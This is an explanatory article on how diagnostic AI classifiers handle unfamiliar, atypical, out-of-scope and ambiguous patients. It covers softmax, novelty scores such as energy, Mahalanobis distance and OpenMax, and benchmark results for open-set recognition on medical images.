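# Deferring unfamiliar and atypical patients to clinicians in diagnostic AI

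## How a diagnostic classifier answers, and four kinds of patient it may get wrong

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes a medical image, a heart tracing or a patient's record and returns a diagnosis from a fixed list. Its developers settle the list before training by collecting examples of each disease on it, and these diseases are the classifier's known classes. Patients can have diseases that are not on the list, so a hospital that uses a classifier needs a way to recognise patients the program should not label and pass them to a clinician without acting on its diagnosis. This handover is called deferral.

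Ge and Wang (2021), in *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks*, write that most diagnostic models rest on a "closed-world assumption" that every disease they encounter in use will have appeared in their training data. This assumption can be far wrong for skin disease. There are hundreds of skin conditions, and the largest public image collection they could find covered eight. Most of the missing conditions are rare, but Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, cite a dermatology study in which hundreds of rare conditions together made up around 20% of cases. Their own test collection has 26 conditions with at least 100 images each and 199 rarer ones, some with a single image, and a classifier for the 26 cannot correctly identify any of the 199.

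### From an image to a set of probabilities

Most current classifiers are neural networks. Layer after layer of arithmetic turns the pixels of an image (or the ages, symptoms and laboratory values of a record) into a long list of numbers, the features. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each known class. That sum is the class's score, and it can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the scores into probabilities, developers usually apply the softmax formula:

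$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, and $K$ is the number of known classes. Suppose a three-class skin classifier scores a photograph 2 for a mole, 0 for melanoma and −1 for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 8.76. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

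The formula cannot assign any probability to an unseen disease because it divides a fixed total among only the listed diseases. A known disease therefore always ranks first, and with three classes its probability is at least a third, whatever the photograph shows.

The top share can also be large for an image that matches every class badly. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all three scores above would leave the probabilities unchanged, and such an image could get the same 84.4% as a textbook mole. If unusual features happen to increase the differences between scores, the top share grows. Doubling the scores to 4, 0 and −2, for example, raises the mole's share to 98%. Training shapes the scores only for images like those in the training set.

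In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical imaging, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, then ran it on videos of robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which showed different instruments. When the classifier answered "grasper", the average probability it gave that answer was 79% on the familiar videos and 94% on the pig videos. A rule that trusted only answers above 90% would have tended to favor the pig videos over the familiar ones.

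Unlike softmax, the sigmoid formula, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts each score to a probability separately, so all the probabilities can be low at once, meaning "none of these". Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, used it to train CheXnet, a well-known chest X-ray model, with outputs for 14 findings and one for "no finding". None of the training images had "none of these" as the right answer, and when they gave the model X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts, it labelled every one as lung disease.

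Softmax has no way to answer "unknown", so developers have to add one. Under Ge and Wang's rule, the model returns "unknown" if some condition on its output holds, and otherwise returns the most probable class. This is open-set recognition, which means naming the known diseases correctly while rejecting cases that belong to none of them. How well the rule works depends on the condition, which can use a confidence threshold (a cut-off on the top probability) or a novelty score (a number that should rise as a case looks less like the training data).

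Some deployed systems don't even use the threshold. A nearly even spread of probabilities is a sign of doubt, but *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that deployed systems often discard the spread and report only a yes or no, which the paper calls "compulsory confidence".

### The measures, with one worked example each

*Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a model for finding heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. Its data came from 24,511 adults with chest pain at five Swedish hospitals, of whom 467 had such a blockage. The **prevalence**, or share of the group with the disease, was 1.9%.

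**Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Here it was 62%, so the model missed 38 of every 100 patients with a blocked artery. **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag. It was 97.4%, so the model wrongly flagged 26 of every 1,000 patients without a blockage.

Those 26 matter more than they seem to because so few of these patients have a blocked artery. Among 10,000 such patients, about 190 would have one, and the model would flag 118 of them. It would also flag about 255 of the 9,810 others, so fewer than a third of the flagged patients would have a blocked artery. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested a model that looks for heart attacks of every type on the electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical tracing of the heart. At the model's upper cut-off, specificity was much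 worse, 88.3%, but 50.8% of the flagged patients were having a heart attack. The share was higher because heart attacks were more common in that study, where the published counts imply that roughly one in five of the patients tested was having one.

**AUROC** needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The Swedish model reached 95.3%, so in about 95 of 100 such pairs the patient with the blockage scored higher. Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate novelty scores, where it is the chance that an unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a familiar one.

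**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* reports that a brain tumour classifier was right in 420 of the 435 predictions it made with more than 90% confidence (96.6%), and in 11 of the 15 it made with between 70% and 90% confidence (73%). This is good calibration, but it describes groups of predictions and can't show which 15 of the 435 high-confidence predictions were wrong.

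### Four kinds of patient

An **unseen condition** is a disease absent from the training categories. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* describes Mihm, a system that covers five core types of skin lesion. Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer, is not among them, but it can look like basal cell carcinoma, which is. Mihm therefore has no correct output for a patient with a Merkel tumour. A novelty score might catch the case, to the extent that the tumour looks different from basal cell carcinoma, and a threshold might catch it if the probabilities happened to be split between lesion types. Mihm's developers plan a separate Merkel check for apparent basal cell carcinomas, which would close the gap for that disease only.

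An **atypical presentation** is a known disease that looks unlike most of its training examples. The classifier may miss it even though the correct diagnosis is among its options. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested this by pooling several collections of skin images, reducing every label to "benign" or "malignant", and holding back one subtype of each for the test. They discarded the least confident answers one by one and averaged the error rate among the remaining answers. This average was 0.5% on familiar images and 49.3% on the held-back subtypes, about the same as random guessing. None of the nine confidence measures they tried got below 45% on those subtypes, so discarding the doubtful answers barely helped.

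That experiment also shows that the border between these two kinds of patient depends on how the developers drew up the list of classes. One of the held-back subtypes was actinic keratosis, a sun-damage lesion that the benchmark counts as malignant. It would have been an unseen condition if the classifier had a separate class for each skin disease. When the only classes are "benign" and "malignant", the same photograph shows an unusual member of a known class, and the correct answer is among the classifier's options.

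An **input outside the intended use** is a case that the developers never meant the system to handle. The intended use specifies the patients, type of image and equipment the system is for. Inputs outside it include a child's scan given to a model for adults, a badly blurred photograph, and an image from a scanner that the developers never tested. Such inputs can have ordinary causes. Wollek and colleagues describe staff mixing up the labels when a patient has several body parts X-rayed, and Ge and Wang mention patients uploading irrelevant pictures. Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, add changes that the people reading the images may not notice, such as a software update to a CT scanner or a shift in who comes for imaging.

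In such a case, the patient's disease may be known and typical, and the classifier may be right, but there is no reason to trust its answer. When Bungert and colleagues held back whole clinics instead of subtypes, the skin classifier's error measure rose only from 0.5% to 0.8%, while for chest X-rays pooled from different sources it rose from 15% to 23%. Novelty scores work best in these cases, though a simple check of the patient's age, the body part and the scanner would often work as well, provided staff entered those correctly. A confidence threshold works poorly, as the pig surgery showed.

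An **ambiguous case** is one that two known diseases fit equally well. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* describes a model that distinguishes squamous cell carcinoma of the skin from a lesion that resembles it. The model mistook one carcinoma for the other lesion, with 59.3% confidence. One of six specialist pathologists agreed with the model, and the reviewers noted that two diagnoses were defensible, depending on how deep the growth went. A threshold is the right tool for such cases. For example, the thyroid ultrasound system in *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images* flags any probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and can suggest further views. A novelty score would probably stay low, because borderline images of two common diseases are familiar.

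In practice, the four kinds of patient are hard to tell apart, partly because a low probability can have more than one cause. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2023) distinguishes cases that are rare in the training data from cases that are inherently ambiguous. More training examples would help with the rare cases, but the ambiguous ones need another test.

### Three hard examples

The reported share of heart attacks that occur without chest pain varies between studies. Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, found that 4.8% of 3,501 Brazilian patients had no pain in the chest or upper abdomen, against about 30% in earlier reports. They attribute part of the gap to definitions. In *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, 24% of 5,418 calls to medical services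 about heart attack patients had no chest pain recorded. Only 40% of those calls led to an emergency ambulance, compared with 90% of calls with chest pain recorded. In the Brazilian hospitals with mortality data, 9.0% of patients without chest or upper abdominal pain died in hospital, against 1.3% of those with typical pain, though the comparison does not adjust for age or other illness.

Software does badly with these patients too. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, entered the records of 100 real heart attack patients into eight public symptom checkers. On average, the checkers ranked heart attack first for 52.5% of patients with typical symptoms and 24% of those with atypical ones. Only 16 patients had atypical symptoms, so that gap could be due to chance. The checkers ranked heart attack in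 the top three for 78% of typical patients and 44% of atypical ones, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear how much these products use AI, if they use it at all.

Whether a system would flag an unfamiliar patient depends on its inputs. The Swedish model's data came only from people with chest pain, so a patient without pain is outside its intended use, and the proper safeguard is a rule that excludes such patients before the model is used. If someone ran the patient's ECG through the model anyway, a novelty score computed from the tracing could not detect the missing pain, because an ECG doesn't record pain. The tracing may also be unhelpful for diagnosis. When researchers used the other ECG model to rule out heart attacks, all 23 it missed in the main group lacked ST elevation, the classic ECG sign. Barros e Silva and colleagues found that 6.1% of attacks without ST elevation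 were pain-free, compared with 2.7% of those with it.

A model that works from symptoms may instead give a high score to the wrong diagnosis. Breathlessness, sweating and malaise are everyday complaints with many causes that are more common, so the patient looks familiar. Neither a novelty score nor a threshold would then help.

Nevoid melanoma is the rare tumour that looks like a common mole. According to *Cutaneous Nevoid Melanoma*, it closely resembles a mole both on the skin and under the microscope. *A Review of Melanoma Subtypes* reports that it makes up no more than 0.5% of melanomas and lacks the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. For a classifier with a melanoma class, this is an atypical presentation, and an especially difficult one because the training data include many of the moles it resembles. Its features would be close to those of moles, so a novelty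 score, which measures distance from the training data as a whole, would be low, and the classifier would give "mole" a high probability.

Bungert and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted the features of skin images from a hospital excluded from training. Some malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. Their features fell deep inside the benign cluster, and the classifier called them benign with high confidence. Deferring such patients to a clinician would not guarantee a correct diagnosis, because doctors also miss nevoid melanoma.

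Softmax can miss a disease when a patient has two at once, because its percentages must add up to 100%. Suppose a retinal image shows both diabetic damage and glaucoma, with scores of 3 and 1, and every other class scores far lower. Softmax turns these scores into 88% and 12%, so the diabetic damage passes an 80% threshold and the glaucoma is missed. If the scores were equal, each disease would get about 50% and the patient would be deferred, but as someone with one disease or the other rather than both. The sigmoid formula turns scores of 3 and 1 into 95% and 73%, which indicates both diseases. A novelty score might also flag the patient if the combination is rare in the training data. Benchmarks tend to leave such cases out. Ge and Wang's retinal collection allowed several labels per image, but they kept only the images with one.

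### Why the confident misreading is hardest

An atypical patient whom the classifier misreads with high confidence gets past both alarms, because both usually rely on the features that produced the error. The brain tumour classifier was well calibrated, but of its 19 errors in 450 test cases, 15 came with more than 90% confidence and none with less than 70%. Deferring every case below 90% would have sent 15 patients to a clinician and caught four errors, but missed the 15 high-confidence errors. Clinicians who reviewed some of the errors judged a number of the scans ambiguous or atypical. The skin pathology model also misread a carcinoma with 99.9% confidence, on a slide where the lesion had been cut at an angle.

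Yuksekgonul and Zou found in their experiments that predictions on atypical inputs were both less accurate and more overconfident. They propose measuring how atypical an input is and using that measure alongside the model's confidence. Another option is to estimate the model's uncertainty separately. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), a chest X-ray model's large errors were disproportionately common among predictions with high uncertainty estimates, and the model had reported some of those errors with high confidence. Such an estimate can therefore catch some errors that a confidence threshold misses, but it seems unlikely to catch the nevoid melanoma, which has no features that would make the model uncertain.

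It is also unclear whether every atypical patient should be deferred. *A pretreatment multiphasic CT-based decision-support model for differentiating pediatric hepatoblastoma* reports a test on 41 patients whose liver tumours looked atypical to human readers. The model was right in 90.2% of them, a senior radiologist in 87.8% and a junior radiologist in 68.3%. This subset is small and exploratory, but a patient who looks atypical to a doctor need not be hard for a model. Deferring these patients to the junior radiologist would have lowered accuracy.

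### Near and far

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the wider task of flagging any input unlike the training data, whether in disease, equipment or population. Researchers grade test cases by how much they differ from that data. In the scheme that Gutbrod and colleagues adapt, near-OOD cases resemble the training data in content or style, and far-OOD cases typically differ in both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines the terms more narrowly. Near-OOD cases belong to classes in the same dataset that were withheld from training, and far-OOD cases come from a different type of imaging. Roughly, a skin disease missing from the classifier's list is near-OOD, and a knee X-ray sent to a chest model is far-OOD.

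Ge and Wang expected images from another medical specialty to be harder to reject than unseen diseases within one. Later benchmarks assume the reverse; *MARVEL* (2026), for instance, puts unseen classes at the hardest end of its scale and everyday photographs at the easy end. The clearest numbers are in a chest X-ray test by Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*. Their detector learned what normal and pneumonia X-rays look like, and then had to pick out three sorts of foreign image:

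| Foreign input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Adult chest X-rays with other findings | 66% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 99.9% |
| Everyday photographs | 100% |

One detector was nearly perfect on two tasks but not much better than guessing on the one that concerns disease. To catch 95% of the unseen findings, it would also have had to flag 85% of the familiar X-rays.

Gutbrod and colleagues offer an explanation, based on tests of 24 detection methods on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. The best method overall measures how far an image lies from the training data at many layers of the network, including early ones, which respond to edges, shapes and colours. It separated new tumour slides from familiar ones almost perfectly when the new slides came from another species, laboratory and scanner, but did much worse when only the tumour type differed. Much of its success therefore came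 from detecting differences in equipment. Methods that rely on the classifier's own probabilities lacked this advantage. A model trained to tell healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease gave almost the same outputs for "healthy" on scans with stroke damage as on familiar scans.

A high score on foreign images is therefore weak evidence about unseen diseases, and a result labelled "near-OOD" may be weak evidence too. Islam and colleagues also report an AUROC of 99.97% for telling healthy brain scans from scans with gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and class this as near-OOD. But the two sets of scans come from different collections, and gliomas can be large, so the score may have little to do with sensitivity to subtle disease. Roy and Ren's skin test is closer to the clinical problem because it measures how well a model separates common conditions from rare ones that were absent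 from training. The best single model they describe reached 79.4%.

*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that the usual near-OOD tests are still too easy to guarantee safety where familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap heavily. It proposes a harder test, "adjacent" OOD, in which the two kinds of case can share almost every feature, such as the same face with a different expression. The nearest medical equivalent would be two lesions on the same patient's skin, photographed with the same camera, where only one has a diagnosis on the classifier's list.

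## How open-set recognition scores unfamiliar patients

A classifier that can answer "unknown" needs a score that separates unfamiliar cases from familiar ones, and researchers have proposed dozens. Much of the theory behind these scores dates to 2013, when Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues defined the problem mathematically in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They pointed out that an ordinary classifier divides the entire space of possible inputs among its known classes, including vast regions where it has no examples. In their illustration, a program learns a boundary that separates dogs from birds and frogs. It then labels every input on one side of that boundary a dog, even an input far from any dog in the training data, such as a raccoon.

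They call the regions far from the training data open space. Open space risk is the share of a class's territory that lies there:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 wherever the classifier accepts input $x$ as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that holds both the open space and the training examples. Suppose a classifier's "melanoma" territory has a volume of 100, and only 20 of that lies near real melanomas. The risk is then 80%. Shrinking the territory to 25 around the same examples cuts the risk to 20%, but a boundary that tight will start to exclude real melanomas that look slightly unusual. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the two kinds of error together:

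$$\min_f \; R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

$R_E$ is the error on the training data, and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how heavily it counts.

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, note that this definition doesn't prescribe how to measure distance or in which space (pixels, features or raw scores). The scores below in effect use different measures and spaces. The definition also counts only regions far from the training data. A disease that looks like a known one may not be in open space, so a classifier with almost no open space risk could still call a Merkel cell carcinoma a basal cell carcinoma.

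### Four scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$. It needs no extra training or data, and most papers use it as the baseline.

Its weakness is easiest to see with two patients. A three-class classifier gives patient A's photograph raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and patient B's 12, 11 and 10. Since softmax depends only on the differences, both patients get probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and no threshold on those can separate them. The energy score can. It uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials, or log-sum-exp:

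$$\mathrm{LSE}(z) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

This score is 2.41 for patient A and 12.41 for patient B. Energy is the same number with a minus sign, so high energy means the patient is unfamiliar. If familiar cases usually score around 12, a cut-off of 8 would flag patient A and accept patient B.

The two scores are closely related. The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the largest raw score minus the log-sum-exp. This difference is −0.41 for both patients. The subtraction removes the overall size of the scores, which energy keeps. That size may be informative, because training raises the scores of images with features the network has learned to use, and an image without those features tends to score low on every class. However, an unseen disease that shows those features will score high, and the energy score will not flag it.

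Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommend using an even simpler measure, the largest raw score alone. With three classes, it differs from the log-sum-exp by at most 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), so the two usually identify the same patients as unfamiliar.

None of these scores limits open space risk. Bendale and Boult argue that the region softmax assigns to a class is unbounded, because raising the top raw score always raises that class's probability, no matter how far the image is from the training data. Energy and the largest raw score have the same problem, since any input with a large enough raw score is accepted. Distance-based scores avoid it because a limit on distance from the training data bounds every class.

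Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case's features $f$ lie from the average features $\mu_k$ of each class, in units of how much the training cases vary:

$$d_k = \sqrt{(f-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_k)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The novelty score is the smallest $d_k$. For example, if a colour feature has a standard deviation of 4 within one class of lesions, a border feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently, then a lesion 4 units from the class average in colour alone is at distance 1, which is ordinary. A lesion 4 units from the average in border alone is at distance 4, which is very unusual. The Euclidean distance would be 4 for both lesions. A common alternative, the nearest-neighbour score, is the distance to a nearby training case, such as the 50th closest, rather than to a class average.

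OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult, turns distance into an explicit probability of "unknown". Before use, the developers:

1. take the training images that the network classified correctly and average their raw scores, class by class;
2. measure how far each of those images lies from its class average;
3. fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances in each class (20 of them in the original experiments).

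The Weibull is a standard curve for extreme values. Here it describes the oddest images that still belong to the class. For a new image at distance $d$ from class $k$, the fitted curve gives a number between 0 and 1 that rises with distance:

$$F_k(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right]$$

The constants $\tau_k$, $\lambda_k$ and $\kappa_k$ come from the fit. OpenMax takes this fraction away from the class's raw score and gives it to a new class, "unknown". It does so for the few top-ranked classes, with less effect at lower ranks, and then applies softmax to the whole list. (The weighting formula printed in the paper runs backwards, keeping most of the score when the image is far away. This account follows the paper's verbal description.)

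For an image with raw scores of 8, 2 and 1, softmax gives the top class 99.7% regardless of the distance. If only the top class is adjusted, an $F$ of 0.25 moves 2 of its 8 points to "unknown", and the class still ranks first with 96%. An $F$ of 0.75 moves 6 points, which puts "unknown" first with 96%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from 1,000 known categories of everyday object, 15,000 from 360 unseen categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns designed to make a network confident. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. This modest gain probably overstates the benefit for unseen diseases, because OpenMax did especially well on the fooling images, which hospitals don't receive. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an unknown closely related to a known class, such as another kind of shark, may fall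 too near the class average for OpenMax to reject it, so they keep a threshold on the top probability as a second check. The same problem is common in medicine, where unfamiliar diseases usually resemble known ones.

*Learning and the Unknown*, a later survey by Boult, summarizes the problem with thresholds as "uncertain is not unknown", meaning that a model can make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar input. The survey also concludes that the distance-based methods of the time, even those that mathematically bound the risk from unknown classes, were inadequate for deep networks.

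That fits the results of *Open Horizons* (2025), a general computer-vision test of four scores (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours) on three ready-made networks. With two of the networks, energy had AUROCs of 65% and 71%, softmax had 60% and 66%, and Mahalanobis distance had 48% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance is the score with a boundary around each class, but the boundary doesn't help if the network places unfamiliar images inside it. With the third network, CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, all four scores had AUROCs between 84% and 88%. The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of score.

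### Packing the known classes tightly

If the features matter most, the next step is to train the network to produce better ones. Several recent medical methods confine each known class to a small region of feature space, with the aim that unseen diseases will fall between these regions.

Liu, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Learning Large Margin Sparse Embeddings for Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, do this with angles. Their network gives every class a direction in feature space, and an image scores highly for a class if its features point the same way. During training, the probability of the correct class $y$ is

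$$\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + e^{st} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the image's features and the direction of class $j$, and $s$ is a scale that the network learns. The margin $m$ is a handicap on the correct class. With a margin of 0.2, an image with a cosine of 0.7 for its own class and 0.6 for another counts as if it had 0.5, so training continues to pull it closer to its own class. The constant $t$ is a fixed score for "none of these", which the correct class must also beat. Liu and colleagues then scatter random points through the feature space, about one per training image, and train the last layer to treat them as unknown. A region stays with a known class only if real images fill it densely.

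They tested the parts separately on BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, hiding four of the eight cell types from training. Without either part, the AUROC for telling hidden types from known ones was 84.7%. The margin part alone raised it to 85.4%, the random points alone to 86.8%, and the two together to 88.6%. Tight packing did little by itself, and most of the benefit depended on the random points, which gave the network something to treat as unknown.

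Simplex classifiers fix the layout in advance. A regular simplex is a set of points that are all the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four. Networks drift towards this arrangement late in ordinary training anyway, an effect known as neural collapse. Aditya, Kumar and Shigwan (2026), in *UCDSC*, assign each known disease to a corner from the start, and their training objective has three parts. One pulls each image towards its corner. Another pushes away a set of background images, for which they use everyday photographs. The last one penalises known images that stray into the space between corners, using the ratio

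$$U = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest corner}}{\text{average distance to the other corners}}$$

$U$ is 0 at a corner and 1 at the centre, where an image is equally far from every class. An image 2 units from its nearest corner and 9 from each of the others has a $U$ of 2/9, or about 0.22. This ratio can also serve as a novelty score.

The network never trains on an unseen disease, so nothing in this scheme forces one into the middle. Sharma and Mourya (2026) prove in *Beyond the Simplex* that the share of unknowns wrongly accepted falls exponentially as the number of feature dimensions grows. In their simulation with four classes, the ratio test accepted 10.5% of unknowns in three dimensions and none of 5,000 in eight. But the proof and the simulation both assume that unknowns point in random directions. An unseen skin cancer that resembles a known one does not, so the guarantee is of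 little use in the most important cases.

Vishal, Aditya and colleagues (2026), in *DMDSC*, adapt the simplex method to datasets where some diseases are much rarer than others. Each class gets its own margin, larger for classes with fewer images:

$$m_c = m_{\min} + (m_{\max} - m_{\min})\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{N}\right)$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of training images in the class and $N$ the total. With their blood cell settings of 35 and 65, a class with 30% of the images gets a margin of 56. The margins of uncommon classes differ much less, at 62 for a class with 10% of the images and 64.7 for one with 1%. That may be why the formula helps only a little. When they thinned out some classes of a skin dataset to a ratio of 10 to 1, the new method's AUROC was 68.0%, against 68.2% for an older simplex classifier with a uniform margin. At 100 to 1, it was 62.6% against 60.2%.

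All of these methods give each disease a single centre, which works poorly for a disease with several typical appearances. If its images form two clusters, the region around a single centre between them also covers the empty space, which adds open space risk. In *Openness-aware multi-prototype learning for open set medical diagnosis*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use several centres, or prototypes, per disease. During training, they also generate fake features of varying difficulty to stand in for unseen diseases, and penalise the network for placing these features near known diseases. They report improvements of about 1.5% in AUROC and 1.2% in OSCR over the best earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy on the known classes.

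### Results on medical images

AUROC measures only whether familiar cases rank above unfamiliar ones, so a system can do well on it and still confuse the known diseases with each other. The open-set classification rate, OSCR, covers both jobs. Later papers credit it to Dhamija, Günther and Boult, in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. For every possible threshold, researchers compute two shares:

- the correct classification rate, which is the share of known-class cases that the system both accepts and labels correctly;
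- the false positive rate, which is the share of unseen-class cases that it wrongly accepts.

OSCR is the area under the curve that plots the share of familiar cases both accepted and correctly labelled against the share of unfamiliar cases wrongly accepted. Roughly, it is the chance that a random familiar case gets the right label and is scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. It therefore cannot exceed either the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar cases or the accuracy on known classes.

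In the table, each cell gives AUROC and then OSCR, averaged over several random choices of which classes to hide.

| Dataset | Classes known / hidden | Liu and colleagues (2023) | Aditya and colleagues | Vishal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST (normal blood cells) | 4 / 4 | 88.6% / 88.0% | 89.9% / 88.8% | 91.1% / 90.5% |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 2 / 2 | 78.9% / 77.8% | 78.1% / 76.6% | 82.7% / 78.7% |
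| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 4 / 3 | – | 81.3% / 71.3% | 81.4% / 73.6% |
| TissueMNIST (kidney cells) | 4 / 4 | – | 74.3% / 53.0% | – |
| Augmented Skin Conditions | 3 / 3 | – | 74.8% / 69.5% | – |

Scores rise slightly with each new method, but the gains are small compared with how much scores vary with the settings researchers choose. On BloodMNIST, Aditya and colleagues beat the older simplex classifier by 0.9 points, but their own method ranged from 86.3% to 90.0% depending on how they weighted its two extra terms. Vishal and colleagues got their best OCTMNIST AUROC, the 82.7% in the table, with both margin terms switched off, and the best with the terms on was 80.3%. So the largest gain in the table can't be due to the class-specific margins that give the method its name.

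Some of the published comparison figures also look wrong. For DIAS, an older method, Aditya and colleagues list an OSCR of 74.6% and an AUROC of 69.7% on DermaMNIST, but OSCR can't exceed AUROC if both come from the same outputs. Vishal and colleagues repeat the OSCR figure and rank DIAS first on that measure, ahead of their own method. They also give two different AUROCs, 67.0% and 61.7%, for what appears to be the same stripped-down version of their model on breast tumour slides. Given these problems, improvements of a point or two are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

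A bigger gap is that neither simplex paper compares its method with a plain softmax or energy score on an ordinary, well-trained classifier. Sharma and Mourya come closest to filling it. They trained networks in four ways, including ordinary training and training with a simplex, froze each one, and applied 11 scores to the same features. Their five benchmarks included BloodMNIST and PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images with six known classes and three hidden ones. The simplex ratio typically did worse than nearest-neighbour distance and scores based on the raw outputs. They conclude that the geometry can usefully guide training but shouldn't be presented as a better detector than the standard ones.

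*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. It adds a separate model, called a normalizing flow, that estimates how probable an image's features are under the training data. On MedMNIST, a family of small medical images that includes BloodMNIST, this model reached an AUROC of 93.8%, against 88.1% for the best of ten existing scores. The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the foreign images included some very different from the training images as well as similar ones, so the result may not carry over to unseen diseases photographed with the same camera. Results on everyday photographs don't settle the question either, because Gutbrod and colleagues found that how methods rank on such photographs poorly predicts how they rank on medical images.

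Ge and Wang had already reached a similar conclusion with older methods. They compared OpenMax with three alternatives: ODIN, which flattens the softmax probabilities before applying a threshold; Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off; and OLTR, which measures distance to class centres. The best method reached an AUROC of 98% on everyday photographs with two classes hidden. With the fewest conditions hidden in each medical dataset, the best method reached 85% on skin lesions, 79% on retinal images and 60% on chest X-rays.

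OpenMax performed best on the skin lesions, while Monte Carlo dropout performed worst there but best on the retinal images. The 85% also looks less reassuring at a working threshold. When OpenMax accepted 95% of the familiar skin lesions, it also accepted 67% of the lesions from the one hidden condition. On chest X-rays, every method accepted at least 87% of the hidden cases at that setting. Ge and Wang partly blame the X-ray labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports without further checking.

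Newer methods don't clearly beat simple scores on unseen diseases. A developer would do better to compare several scores on the hospital's own images than to pick the one that ranked highest on a published benchmark.

### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

Vaze and colleagues offer a more encouraging explanation for the strength of simple scores. On the standard benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for rejecting unknown ones. They then trained the plain baseline for longer, with more varied images and other standard improvements, and used its largest raw score to reject unknowns. It beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. With the same improvements, the leading specialised method was hardly better than the baseline. On this view, much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition came from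 comparing new methods with badly trained old ones.

Their explanation is that a network that generalises well should also have better calibrated probabilities, so low confidence becomes a more trustworthy sign of a problem, such as an image that belongs to no known class.

The 0.95 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it pools datasets that range from handwritten digits to photographs of many kinds of object, and an easy dataset raises both of the measures being correlated. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where only the network changed and the known classes stayed the same, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. It was nearly perfect among networks of a single design. All of this evidence comes from everyday images, although the literature review in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards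 Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) treats the pattern as general.

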